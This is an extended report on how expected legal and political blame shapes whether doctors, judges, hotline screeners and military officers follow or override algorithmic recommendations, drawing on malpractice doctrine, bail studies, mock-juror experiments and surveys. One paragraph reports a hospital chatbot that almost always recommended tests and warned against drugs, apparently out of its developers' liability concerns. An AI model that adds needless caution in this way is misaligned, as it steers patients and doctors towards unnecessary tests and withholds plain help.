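A doctor can be negligent for dismissing an alert that was probably false. Courts weigh the size of a risk and the seriousness of the harm against the burden of taking precautions. Suppose an alert has a 5% chance of being true, a missed bleed does $2 million of harm, and a second look would catch half of the true bleeds. On average, a second look would prevent $50,000 of harm and take a radiologist a few minutes. Skipping it is hard to defend, even though 19 in 20 of these alerts are false. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, cautions that English courts weigh these factors by judgement rather than arithmetic, and that when a system is opaque, nobody may know the individual patient's risk.

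The software's output also matters to causation. Even if the radiologist barely glanced at the scan, the patient has to prove that a careful look would have found the bleed in time to spare him the t-PA. A correct alert helps him prove this, but if the software missed the bleed too, the radiologist can more easily argue that it was too faint for anyone to see. Overriding the software can therefore be legally riskier than following it, even if no rule forbids overriding. The same inference about visibility may have influenced the mock jurors.

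### Eight scenarios and four injuries

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) is the best-known attempt to work out what the law implies. It considers eight scenarios, which vary by whether the AI recommends standard or nonstandard care, whether it is right, and whether the doctor follows its advice. In four of them, the doctor follows correct advice or rejects wrong advice, so the patient is not harmed and has no claim. The table covers the other four. Its last column ranks the ratings US adults gave in the 2020 chemotherapy study by Tobia and colleagues, which was based on these scenarios.

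| The AI's advice | What the doctor did | Liability under the 2019 analysis | How reasonable the public found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care, and right | Rejected it | Yes | Least reasonable |
| Standard care, but wrong | Followed it | No | Most reasonable |
| Nonstandard care, and right | Rejected it | No | Third |
| Nonstandard care, but wrong | Followed it | Yes | Second |

Doctors are liable in one of the two overrides and one of the two decisions to follow. Liability depends on whether the doctor gave standard care. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes the conclusion that the "safest" use of medical AI is therefore to confirm what a doctor already meant to do. Price and colleagues were unhappy with this because it gives doctors a reason to ignore AI in the cases where it could improve on ordinary care.

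The public agreed with the legal analysis about the best and worst cases but reversed the order of the two in the middle. In a real case, though, a doctor who rejected unusual advice and gave standard care might never face a jury, because the judge could end the case before trial if nobody could reasonably dispute that she had followed accepted practice. Courts also accept that competent doctors differ, so she may be safe even if only a respectable minority of her profession would have done the same. If expert witnesses disagree about what standard care was, the case may still reach a jury, but the judge will instruct the jurors on the law. Participants in the chemotherapy study received no such instructions.

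The four injuries in the table also fit a choice between treatments better than they fit a missed bleed. Everyone agrees that a radiologist should report bleeding, so one who misses it can't argue that leaving it out was standard care. The dispute is about whether a competent radiologist would have seen it, and a judge will usually leave that to the jury. The attitudes found in experiments with mock jurors probably matter more in her case than in the chemotherapy case.

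### A standard that can change

The 2019 analysis treats standard care as fixed, but the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, has since revised its account of the malpractice test. The revision is in a restatement of malpractice law approved in 2024, a summary that courts may adopt but do not have to follow. The older test looked to what doctors in the specialty customarily do. UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* describes the new test as informed by custom but not determined by it.

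Under the restatement, a doctor must show the care, skill and knowledge that similar providers regard as competent. Mello quotes its comment on custom: "It should be no defense that many other providers render similarly deficient care." Aaron, Robertson and King (2025), in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, see a shift towards evidence-based medicine but expect many courts to keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now. States may adopt the new test at different times, or only in part.

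The change could hurt both doctors who override the software and doctors who follow it. If radiologists in a busy department routinely dismiss a certain kind of alert without a second look, one of them could cite that habit as a defence under the older test. Under the restatement, a jury could find the whole department careless. It could also find a department careless if everyone there signs off on the software's all-clears.

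A doctor who rejects correct but unusual advice may lose the most legal protection under the restatement. Under the 2019 analysis, she is protected because she gave standard care. A jury applying the restatement could ask whether standard care had fallen behind the evidence, and her lawyer would have to explain why she rejected a recommendation that had kept up with it. The restatement also gives weight to evidence-based guidelines, so her defense would be weaker still if a guideline endorsed the software.

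### Could the law come to require deference?

*When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) argues that malpractice law might push doctors to defer to AI. Once a system is demonstrably better at diagnosis than doctors, a hospital that does without it is taking an avoidable risk, and courts will come to treat using the system as the standard of care. Doctors who rely on it will then meet that standard and face less liability than before. A doctor who overrides it will be taking "a terrible malpractice risk" if the machine is significantly more likely than she is to be right.

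The argument better supports a duty to use the system than a duty to obey it. A doctor can consult software, as the standard of care requires, and still reject its answer. Froomkin and colleagues themselves say that a doctor who believes the machine's diagnosis is wrong has a duty to step in, and that accepting a plainly absurd diagnosis could be negligent. She would then have to override the machine whenever she believed it was wrong, and could be liable if she was mistaken.

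Whether she was liable would depend on why she believed it. In the invented example of the aid that was right in 11 of 16 disagreements, a jury could reasonably find that mere disagreement was a poor reason to override. But if she knew something about the patient that the aid did not, the jury could infer much less about her case from its average record.

Froomkin and colleagues do not welcome the outcome they predict. If doctors stop overriding the system, the records used to train later systems will mostly be cases that earlier systems diagnosed, and a persistent error may become very hard to notice. They propose making meaningful human participation part of the standard of care, which they accept would be expensive.

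Berz argues that an AI system's better average accuracy does not create a duty to defer to it. Under the English *Bolam* test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did. *Bolitho* later added that this opinion must be logically defensible. Berz argues that a duty to follow AI could arise only if regulators had approved the system, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) had endorsed it, it suited the patient, and the doctor could understand in clinical terms why it gave its answer. Even then, rejecting the advice would not in itself be negligent, but the doctor would need to give a reasoned clinical explanation.

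She also considers the doctor who follows an endorsed system that turns out to be wrong. That doctor starts within the bounds of reasonable practice, but can still be negligent if she ignores the system's known limits or other evidence about the patient. So even on an account written to preserve clinical judgement, a doctor who overrides an endorsed system has more to justify than one who follows it. Berz thinks courts can draw inferences from missing evidence that a party should have kept, so a court might count it against the overriding doctor if she kept no record of her reasons.

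Medical Economics (2025) reports on focus groups with 18 surgeons from the United States and the EU. The surgeons did not see AI as part of the current standard of care, though many expected it to become so, and they generally accepted that final responsibility was theirs. Eighteen surgeons are too few to establish what the profession thinks, but a court deciding what competent surgeons do would hear from witnesses much like them.

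### The cases so far

Very few reported cases resemble one in which someone rejected a correct recommendation. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, in health care and elsewhere. None of the four health-care cases they name is about a doctor who overrode correct advice. In one, a confusing screen led doctors to think they had scheduled medication when they had not. The others concerned a surgical microscope whose software a hospital had allegedly failed to update, an infusion pump that someone had reprogrammed wrongly, and doctors who followed software that was wrong. In Stanford Health Policy's *Exploring Liability Risks of Using AI Tools in Patient Care*, Mello calls the courts' signals about AI in particular "pretty faint".

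In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, which reached the Alabama Supreme Court in 2023, doctors followed a heart-screening program that had classified a young man with a family history of congenital heart defects as normal. He died weeks later. The claim against the doctors could go to trial on the allegation that they should have scrutinised the result or reached the right answer themselves. The court dismissed an ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the developer's licence left the final decision to the doctors.

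The court in *Sampson* only let the claim go to trial, which is not a finding of negligence. But the case gives some support to the view that deferring offers little protection, since the doctors could not end it just by pointing to the program. The licence also worked much as Elish's moral crumple zone would suggest, because the developer sought to avoid a claim by relying on the doctors' control over the decision.

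The closest precedent for ignored warnings involves much simpler software. In *Happel v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2002), a pharmacy filled a customer's prescription for a painkiller that was dangerous given her allergies, which it had recorded in a computer system meant to catch such conflicts. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a pharmacy with this knowledge had a duty to warn the customer or her doctor. The duty came from what the pharmacy knew about her and the drug, not from any obligation to obey a computer. A disputed brain scan is a much harder case, because an alert about a faint bleed is an estimate rather than a known fact like a recorded allergy.

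No published ruling from 2025 or 2026 appears to have depended on a doctor's rejection of correct AI advice. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* finds no clear framework even for claims against AI developers. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) notes that US law holds doctors accountable for malpractice whether or not they used AI, and that no federal statute makes them share responsibility with an AI system in every case where it influences care.

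The lack of rulings is weak evidence that overriding is safe. Mello points out that few negligent injuries lead to claims, let alone published decisions. A doctor who asks her lawyer how courts treat overrides will get an answer based mostly on general principles and experiments with mock jurors.

### Judges cannot be sued but can lose their jobs

Surden's judge, by contrast, is immune from damages for her judicial acts, even mistaken or malicious ones, unless she clearly had no jurisdiction, as the US Supreme Court confirmed in *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978). If a defendant she released kills someone, the victim's family cannot sue her for negligence, whether she overrode a risk score or followed it. Her risks are instead losing an election, a disciplinary complaint or criticism in the press.

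Voters can punish a judge who was not legally at fault. In 2016 Aaron Persky, a California judge, sentenced Brock Turner, a Stanford student convicted of sexual assault, to six months in jail, broadly as the probation department had recommended. The state's judicial disciplinary commission cleared Persky of misconduct, but voters removed him in 2018. Following the recommendation did not protect him, though it came from people rather than an algorithm.

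The case of Darrell Brooks is close to Surden's example. In November 2021 Brooks drove into a Christmas parade in Waukesha, Wisconsin, and killed six people while free on $1,000 bail from a Milwaukee court. A risk assessment had rated him a high risk. The elected district attorney, John Chisholm, said that the prosecutor who asked for that bail had never seen the assessment because nobody had loaded it into the office's system. The release went against the score, but the prosecutor had not knowingly overridden it. Much of the public's anger still fell on Chisholm, and some residents asked the governor to remove him.

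In San Francisco in 2017, a judge released Lamonte Mims in line with a pretrial risk tool called the Public Safety Assessment. Prosecutors later charged him with a murder committed days after his release. The *San Francisco Chronicle* reported that staff had miscalculated his score by leaving out an earlier jail term, and that the correct score would have counted against release. That error gave critics something to blame besides the judge. She might have been blamed more if the tool had scored him correctly and still rated him a low risk.

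A New Jersey mother sued the foundation behind the same tool after a man on pretrial release allegedly killed her son. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court rejected her claim because the assessment was not a product under the state's product liability law. The judge was immune and the tool's creator was not liable, so the public was left to decide whom to blame.

Two cases and a recall cannot measure a blame asymmetry, especially since reporters had little reason to cover the many releases that ended without incident. Still, these examples suggest that a judge's exposure to blame depends heavily on how a story develops after the crime, which she can't predict when she decides.

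### Who has to give reasons

Some rules protect independent judgement by requiring it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing but not to let it determine the sentence. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. This mainly burdens judges who follow the score, because a high risk rating is not enough to justify a sentence.

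New Jersey's bail law requires a judge who sets release conditions contrary to the risk assessment's recommendation to explain why in the release order. She can still disagree, but overriding the recommendation takes more work than following it and puts her reasons on record, where a reporter or an opponent can quote them. The record could also help her if her reasons were good.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse the output, and can stay aware of automation bias. It does not shield those people from liability, whether they override correct advice or follow wrong advice. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it, so negligence claims remain mostly a matter for national law.

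Most US state legislation on AI in health care does not address how a jury should treat a doctor who overrode an algorithm's correct advice at the bedside. For example, a California law in force since 2025 requires a licensed clinician, not an algorithm alone, to make the decision when a health insurer denies care as medically unnecessary. AJMC lists an Oregon ban on AI using titles such as "nurse" and an Illinois restriction on AI in therapy.

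A federal rule against discrimination in health care gives doctors a reason to question some recommendations. According to the American Medical Association (AMA), the rule requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and mitigate discriminatory harm from algorithms. A doctor who always followed a tool she knew to be biased would risk breaching the rule. But the rule doesn't protect a doctor from a malpractice claim if she suspected bias, overrode the tool and was wrong.

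### The AMA's proposal

The AMA, the largest US physicians' group, wants to change liability rules. Its October framework, described in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026), divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. It also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which determine who pays if a patient sues.

*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in November the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when AI products injure patients despite being used as intended. The AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations, and it wants hospitals and insurers to be responsible for harmful errors by products they require physicians to use. One of its concerns is that a physician may be unable to check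 a plausible recommendation based on outdated diagnoses or incomplete laboratory results.

This would protect a doctor who follows bad advice, but probably not one who overrides good advice, because in that case the product did not injure the patient. Her lawyer could argue that rejecting an output is part of using the tool as intended, but the injury would still come from her decision.

If legislators protected only doctors who follow the advice, they would make overriding relatively riskier. The doctor in the earlier example had to be more than 60% sure the advice was wrong before overriding became the safer choice. If the new law halved the blame for following, she would have to be more than 75% sure, and if it removed that blame entirely, she would have to be certain.

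The AMA has a fair case for protecting a doctor whose employer makes her use a tool she cannot check. Legislators could also protect doctors who override the tool, by covering any doctor who examined the evidence and recorded a sound reason for her decision, whether she followed the tool or not. Such a doctor should already have a good defence to negligence, so the protection would mainly end the case sooner, before a jury hears that the software was right.

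## Whether expected blame changes what judges and doctors decide

The doctor who had to be 60% or 75% sure before overriding was facing invented amounts of blame. The shares of mock jurors who sided against the radiologist in the brain bleed study are more realistic stand-ins: 72.9 for O, the blame for wrongly overriding, and 50.0 for F, the blame for wrongly following. A radiologist who cares only about blame should then override when the chance that the advice is wrong is above

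O / (O + F) = 72.9 / (72.9 + 50.0) = 59%

Suppose she thinks the software is 55% likely to be wrong. Her expected blame is 0.55 × 50.0 = 27.5 if she follows it and 0.45 × 72.9 = 32.8 if she overrides it, so she follows it even though she thinks it is probably wrong.

| Case | O | F | How sure she must be that the advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blame (invented) | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Missed cancer, mock jurors | 78.7 | 63.5 | 55% |
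| Missed brain bleed, mock jurors | 72.9 | 50.0 | 59% |
| Little blame for following (invented) | 72.9 | 20 | 78% |
| Almost no blame for following (invented) | 72.9 | 1 | 99% |

With the jurors' figures, fear of blame changes her decision only when she puts the chance of an error between 50% and 59%. If her estimate rarely falls in that range, fear of blame will rarely affect what she decides. The pressure to follow the software becomes severe only if doing so protects her from blame almost completely.

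### What the threshold leaves out

The 59% threshold is based on the share of jurors who side with a patient, and it holds if patients are equally likely to sue after either mistake. If a dismissed alert on the record made a lawyer twice as likely to take the case, the threshold would rise to 74%.

The formula also leaves out any credit she would get for a good override. If saving a patient from the software's mistake earned her credit worth 30 points on the same scale, the threshold would fall to 48%. But she would get that credit only if someone noticed, and a patient whose treatment went well has little reason to ask what the software recommended.

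She presumably cares about the patient too. If she counted his injury as 200 points whichever mistake caused it, the threshold would be 52%, close to what it would be if she didn't fear blame.

A more serious problem is that no juror judged a radiologist who had raised a false alarm. Suppose 20 jurors in 100 would side against her for a false alarm, whether or not the software had raised it first. Fear of blame would lead her to follow an alert unless she was 78% sure it was false, but to override an all-clear if she thought it at least 29% likely to be wrong. It would push her towards reporting bleeds, and so towards agreeing with the software only when it reported one.

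Hospitals can change these numbers. If reading the scan twice lowered O to 52.9, as in the later juror experiment, and left F at 50, the threshold would be 51%. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says each practice has to decide for itself how to trade reading time against liability.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

The best evidence that expected blame changes real decisions comes from judges. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky between March 2011 and June 2013. A court officer scored each arrested person on a 12-question checklist, phoned a judge and reported whether the risk of misconduct was low, moderate or high. The judge then set bail within minutes.

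In June 2011 a new state law recommended lenient bail, meaning release without posting money, for all defendants at low or moderate risk. It recommended nothing for those at high risk, and the scoring stayed the same. A defendant with 10 points out of 24 therefore had the same risk label before and after the law, but lenient bail was recommended only afterwards.

The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who got lenient bail rose from 31% by 15 percentage points relative to the share of high-risk defendants, which hardly changed. Albright also compared defendants just below the cut-off score of 14 with those just above it. After the law, those just below were 13.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail. Part of that gap existed before the recommendation, because the label also changed from moderate to high at 14 and more of the people just above the cut-off had felony convictions.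 She subtracted the 6.1-percentage-point gap from before the law, which left 7.6 percentage points. Since 16% of defendants just above the cut-off got lenient bail, the recommendation raised leniency near the cut-off by almost half.

Judges already had the risk level, so a recommendation that only told them how risky someone was should have changed nothing. Albright therefore thinks it changed the consequences judges would face for a mistake. In her model, a judge suffers when someone they released commits a crime, and a lenient recommendation protects the judge's reputation, because the judge can say they did what the legislature advised. If that halved the blame for a release that went wrong, the judge could accept twice the risk of misconduct for the same expected blame.

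This is Surden's argument working in the opposite direction, with a recommendation making release safer for the judge instead of more dangerous.

### Other explanations for the Kentucky result

Some judges may have started considering the risk levels only when the law required it, in which case the law did give them new information. Albright estimates that judges were already using the levels in about 81% of cases, and adjusting for this lowers the effect at the cut-off from 7.6 points to 6.2. She also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors, for whom judges would almost certainly have expected the label "low risk". Lenient bail still rose by 14 to 15 points in this group, from 66%.

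The law ran to about 150 pages and also changed other things, including which minor offences led to arrest, so Albright removed those offences from her data. Because the scoring method had changed that March, she had only about three months of cases from before the law, which makes the estimate of the earlier gap imprecise.

These checks make it likely that the recommendation itself changed decisions, but they do not establish that it did so because judges feared blame. Judges had to give a reason for overriding it, and although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough, even a small obstacle can make people accept a default. Judges may also have thought they ought to do what the legislature asked, or learned from the recommendation how much risk other people considered acceptable.

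Another result is weak evidence that the recommendation gives judges political cover. The recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants responded to it less. Albright suggests that those judges expected less political protection in more racially mixed places. But the relationship is no longer statistically significant once she accounts for whether a county is rural. Comparing judges who faced a close election with judges about to retire would test the idea more directly.

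### Judges who override anyway

Even after the law, the Kentucky averages imply that judges refused lenient bail in roughly half of the cases where it was recommended, so they were far from treating the recommendation as an order. They may still have feared blame, because they might have refused lenient bail more often if the recommendation had not given them cover.

The direction of overrides is harder to reconcile with fear of blame. The bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied overrode recommendations to detain far more often than recommendations to release. Judges who were mainly protecting themselves should have been most reluctant to release someone the algorithm had rated dangerous. The algorithm may have recommended detention in many cases where the judges saw little danger, but they were still willing to go on record against it.

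Judges can also avoid blame for overriding a tool by ignoring it altogether. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other legal officials in Pennsylvania about a new sentencing tool. The judges overwhelmingly ignored it, and some did not know that their courts were supposed to be using it. The tool suggested ordering more information about low- and high-risk defendants but did not show judges a risk score. The information often came in a report that judges did not find useful. One judge told Pruss, "I was elected to be a judge, not a robot." A tool like this creates little fear of blame, since a reporter would struggle to present an unread suggestion as an ignored warning.

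### Citing the score when it helps

Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large US criminal courts and found a lot of fear of decisions that turn out badly. One judge said the worst nightmare was releasing someone on a lower bond who then hurts somebody. Judges in one county had a rule, named after the local newspaper, against making a decision today that would put them in the paper tomorrow.

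But these judges sometimes went against the score. They cited it when it supported what they wanted to do, and when it did not, they said "despite the [risk score]" and gave other reasons. One judge routinely dismissed high scores that she thought rested on old criminal records, such as the score of a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack. Esthappan later watched her detain a man with a low score because he was accused of using a gun with an extended magazine.

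Another judge admitted using the score to justify a release that a victim opposed. The score gave him reputational cover, but he chose when to use it. Agreement between scores and decisions can overstate the scores' influence, because a judge may decide first and cite the score afterwards. Citing scores afterwards cannot fully explain the change in judges' decisions in Kentucky, unless many of them had already wanted to be more lenient and were waiting for an excuse.

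Esthappan concludes that judges face political risk when they release someone against the score, but none when they are harsher than it advises. The evidence is what judges said about themselves, and a judge who detained people out of fear might not admit it or realise it. Judges also had other reasons to rely on scores. One found them most useful when he had not had time to read the file before court.

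### Call screeners and the wrong scores

Workers at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, face a similar choice when they decide whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, software has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied what the workers did when a technical fault made some of the scores wrong.

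The workers took the software into account. After it arrived, they investigated 77% of the cases that it should have placed in the highest-risk group, up from 65% of similar cases before, and they investigated fewer of the rest than before. But when the fault made a score too low, they investigated the case more often than cases with the same true score and no error, and the ones they investigated were also more likely to need services. They could still hear the caller's account and look up the family's records, which gave them a way to notice that something was missing.

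However, the fault was not random. It may have affected families whose danger was obvious for other reasons, and most of the wrong scores were close to the correct scores.

These overrides were also the safer choice for the worker. If she investigates a low-scoring family and finds nothing, she has wasted some time and distressed the family, but if she leaves a child in danger, she could face a public inquiry. The study therefore shows that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes when their own judgement favours the cautious choice, but it provides much less evidence about overriding a warning.

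Its most relevant evidence comes from 41 cases that the fault wrongly placed in the highest-risk group, where a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Workers seemed to investigate these cases more often than they should have, though there were too few to be sure. Fear of being wrong could explain this, but so could the trouble of asking a supervisor.

Expecting to answer for a decision can also make people more careful. Fogliato and colleagues cite earlier research in which social accountability reduced automation bias. A worker who knows she will have to explain herself may check the records before accepting a score, rather than accept it because agreeing with it is easier to defend.

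### What doctors do

Doctors were changing their decisions to avoid lawsuits long before AI, a practice researchers call defensive medicine. According to *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025), it includes ordering more tests and procedures, spending longer explaining risks, referring patients to specialists and taking on a narrower range of work. None of these precautions requires a doctor to follow an algorithm's recommendation. A radiologist who doubts an alert could order another scan or ask a colleague instead of choosing between following the alert and overriding it.

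More liability does not necessarily make doctors defer more to AI. In the theoretical model in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026), doctors use AI too little when liability is moderate, because they worry about being held responsible. They use it too much when liability is high, because the threat of liability has also led the developer to make the software more accurate.

Only one experiment here varied something close to legal exposure and measured doctors' decisions. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in several sessions and say whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. The AI results were fake, and 12 were deliberately wrong. In one session the radiologists believed the AI's results would be kept on file, and in another that they would be deleted.

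For the eight healthy patients whom the AI wrongly flagged, radiologists recommended a follow-up scan 51.4% of the time without AI, 80.5% when they thought the AI's result would be deleted and 86.0% when they thought it would be kept. When the AI wrongly cleared a patient with cancer, radiologists missed the cancer 26.7% of the time when they thought the result would be deleted and 33.0% when they thought it would be kept, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

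Radiologists followed wrong alerts more often when there would be a record of their disagreement, but the record accounts for about a sixth of the rise in false alarms. The rest appeared even when they thought nobody would keep the result. The analysis covered five radiologists, and the 5.5-point difference amounts to about two readings out of 40. None of them faced a real patient or a possible lawsuit, and a real record might have mattered more to them.

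Doctors sometimes order extra tests for reasons other than fear. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some outpatients at a Chinese hospital access to a chatbot before they saw a doctor. Testing rose by 2.7 percentage points, from 23% of visits, and prescriptions fell by 4.6 points, from 87%. The chatbot had recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time and had almost always warned about drugs, which could explain a pattern that otherwise looks like defensive medicine. The changes were concentrated among doctors who said they were open to patients' input. Chen and colleagues trace the chatbot's caution to its developers' concern about their own liability, so the extra tests may reflect the developers' fear of lawsuits rather than the doctors'.

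### What doctors say they fear

Surveys and interviews show more fear of blame than experiments have been able to link to behaviour. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who used software to detect brain bleeds. Of these, 32.3% felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the software, and one wrote that it could "potentially 'frame' me".

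Yet only two of the 65 respondents said they trusted the software when it conflicted with their first impression, and fewer than one in five found its rate of false alarms acceptable. The survey did not record how often they overrode the software, but their answers suggest that they still used their own judgement. Their unease may affect their work in other ways, since 30.8% said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions, and some comments mentioned unnecessary consultations.

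Much of this fear of lawsuits may have little to do with AI. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which over 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. To find out how much the software adds to it, researchers would have to ask the same radiologists how vulnerable they feel when they have no software to override.

Other doctors worry about both following and overriding AI, or hope that it will protect them. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, three of 20 British interviewees worried about the legal consequences of not following a recommendation, while two thought AI could help them document the reasons for their decisions. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* thought that a colleague who trusted the machine would still be at fault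 if the patient died by suicide.

Mansi and Riedl (2025) argue in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* that a doctor who expects to be liable for disregarding AI may hesitate to use her own judgement, while one who expects to be liable whatever she does may disregard the AI altogether. The ten physicians they interviewed still saw clinical judgement as their best protection, but worried that in a busy hospital they or their colleagues would slip into accepting the AI's decision, which could happen through haste alone.

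### The blame people expect and the blame they get

The threshold depends on what a decision-maker thinks will happen to her, and she may be wrong. If Albright's explanation is right, Kentucky's judges acted as though a recommendation would protect them. But when Ozer and colleagues asked the public about a judge who followed an algorithm, people did not blame her any less. The Kentucky judges may have overestimated their protection, or they may have understood their situation better than a survey can show. They could point to a law passed by elected politicians, and they had more to fear from a newspaper or an election opponent than from an average member of the public.

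Doctors' expectations are just as uncertain. Tacconelli and colleagues note that people generally think malpractice worries discourage doctors from following AI, although mock jurors in the United States are harder on doctors who reject it. The radiologists who feel vulnerable when they override AI have a more accurate view of how these jurors judge. The medical students in Pezzo and Pezzo's study also predicted laypeople's judgements well, but they were predicting answers to a questionnaire, not their own chances of being sued.

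A mistaken expectation about blame can reverse the pressure on a doctor to follow or reject advice. Suppose she thinks that 80 jurors in 100 would find against her for following wrong advice to do something unusual, but only 40 would for rejecting correct advice. To limit her expected blame, she would reject any such advice that she thought had more than a 33% chance of being wrong, including advice she thought had a 60% chance of being correct. If jurors were in fact harsher about the rejection, she would be increasing her legal risk while trying to reduce it, and her patients would lose the benefit of good advice.

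Better information might not quickly correct a doctor's view of her legal risk. Mansi and Riedl cite research showing that doctors misjudge this risk even as they change their practice to reduce it, and that changes in malpractice policy have had little effect on how much risk they perceive. A law protecting doctors who carefully override an algorithm could therefore change the outcomes of malpractice cases well before it changed doctors' decisions.

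## Whether fear of blame deters officers from overriding military systems

No published study appears to have measured how superiors, courts or the public judge an officer who overrode a correct recommendation. The claim that fear of blame deters officers from overriding is inferred from evidence about doctors and judges. For the claim to hold, someone with power over the officer has to blame her more for a failed override than for following a recommendation that fails. The officer also has to expect this, and that expectation has to change her decision.

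Her advice comes from a military decision support system, software that produces assessments, target nominations or courses of action for commanders and staff to accept or reject. One example is the US military's Maven Smart System. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that in the war against Iran, Maven brought senior commanders information within minutes that used to take hours or days. In earlier use, 20 people working with it performed about as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. With so few people handling each target, there may be fewer to catch a mistake or share the blame for it.

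The closest experiment on blame is in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025), which asked a representative sample of the US public about drone operators whose mistakes killed civilians. People blamed the operator less when the machine had more autonomy, whereas in the drunk-driving study, following an algorithm gave the judge no protection from blame. The drone result does not settle how people would judge an officer who accepted a machine's advice, because an operator whose machine acts on its own has not accepted its advice.

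In *Bad, mad, and cooked*, Devitt (2022) argues that layers of software can nudge or coerce operators into accepting an algorithm's assessment, and that society will probably punish the operators when something goes wrong. She holds that people deserve moral blame only if they understood the situation, were able to intervene and were free to choose. An officer misinformed by the system may not have understood the situation, while one who dismissed a correct warning had been given the right information. Devitt does not compare these cases, but her conditions would excuse the misinformed officer more easily.

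In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) is much less forgiving of an officer who follows the algorithm. He considers trusting it without question ethically no better than ordering fire on an unverified report. If superiors and investigators agree with him, deferring to the algorithm does little to protect an officer from blame.

### Who would judge the officer

The armed forces have no close counterpart to the malpractice juries that mock jurors stand in for. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1950 *Feres* decision bars service members from suing the government over injuries connected with their service, and federal law excludes claims arising from combat in wartime. If soldiers die because an officer declined a strike, their families will almost never be able to bring her before a civil jury.

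Her superiors matter more, because they can give her a poor evaluation or remove her from command without proving that she was negligent. In Filler's example, a US Navy captain is asleep in her cabin when her ship has a negligent collision. The Navy relieves her anyway, because it holds a captain responsible for everything the ship does. This standard is harsher than malpractice law, but it gives her no reason to follow software rather than override it, since she would lose her command either way.

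Superiors also know things that jurors do not, such as how often the system raises false alarms. But a general who championed the system might find it easier to criticise an officer who ignored it than to admit that it was wrong when another officer trusted it.

After a serious incident, a commander usually appoints an investigating officer, who can examine the system's records and question the people who maintain it. In the US Army, the investigating officer decides what probably happened and recommends a response, which the commander accepts or rejects. Unlike a juror, he can ask for any evidence he thinks is missing, but he also already knows the outcome, as a juror does.

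A court martial is the least likely of these and the most serious. A commander selects the members, who act as the jury, from the armed forces. They can convict only if the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt, whereas a malpractice jury needs only to find negligence more likely than not. The US offence closest to malpractice is dereliction of duty, which can include negligence. A software recommendation is not an order, so rejecting it is not disobedience, though a superior could order staff to follow it.

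Under the law of war, courts also judge an officer's use of force by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. In 1948 a US tribunal at Nuremberg applied this standard to Lothar Rendulic, a German general who had devastated northern Norway because he expected a Soviet advance that never came. It acquitted him on that charge because he had honestly judged the destruction necessary, given what he knew.

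The rule guards against outcome bias, but it may protect an officer who overrode a warning less than one who followed a false all-clear, because the warning was part of the information the first officer had.

The public knows the least, because much of the evidence is secret and people may never learn the officer's name or what the system recommended. After a 2026 strike on an Iranian elementary school killed at least 175 people, mostly schoolgirls, some speculated that an AI model was partly to blame. Lawfare argued that the fault lay instead in how the Defense Department selects targets. In such a case, the public may blame the software, the department or the president before the officer who approved the strike.

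Politicians can still pass that anger down to those below them. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, expects that political and military leaders who adopted a machine's recommendations in a failed war could face anything from censure to removal. He also suggests that congressional approval of the military's use of AI might shield commanders when accidents happen. Kentucky's judges may have seen their bail law as similar protection.

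### Declining a strike and striking against a warning

How much an override exposes an officer depends on what the system told her to do.

| The system's advice | She follows it, and it was wrong | She overrides it, and it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | The strike kills civilians or friendly troops | The enemy survives and may kill her own side's troops |
| Do not strike | The enemy survives and may kill her own side's troops | The strike kills civilians or friendly troops |

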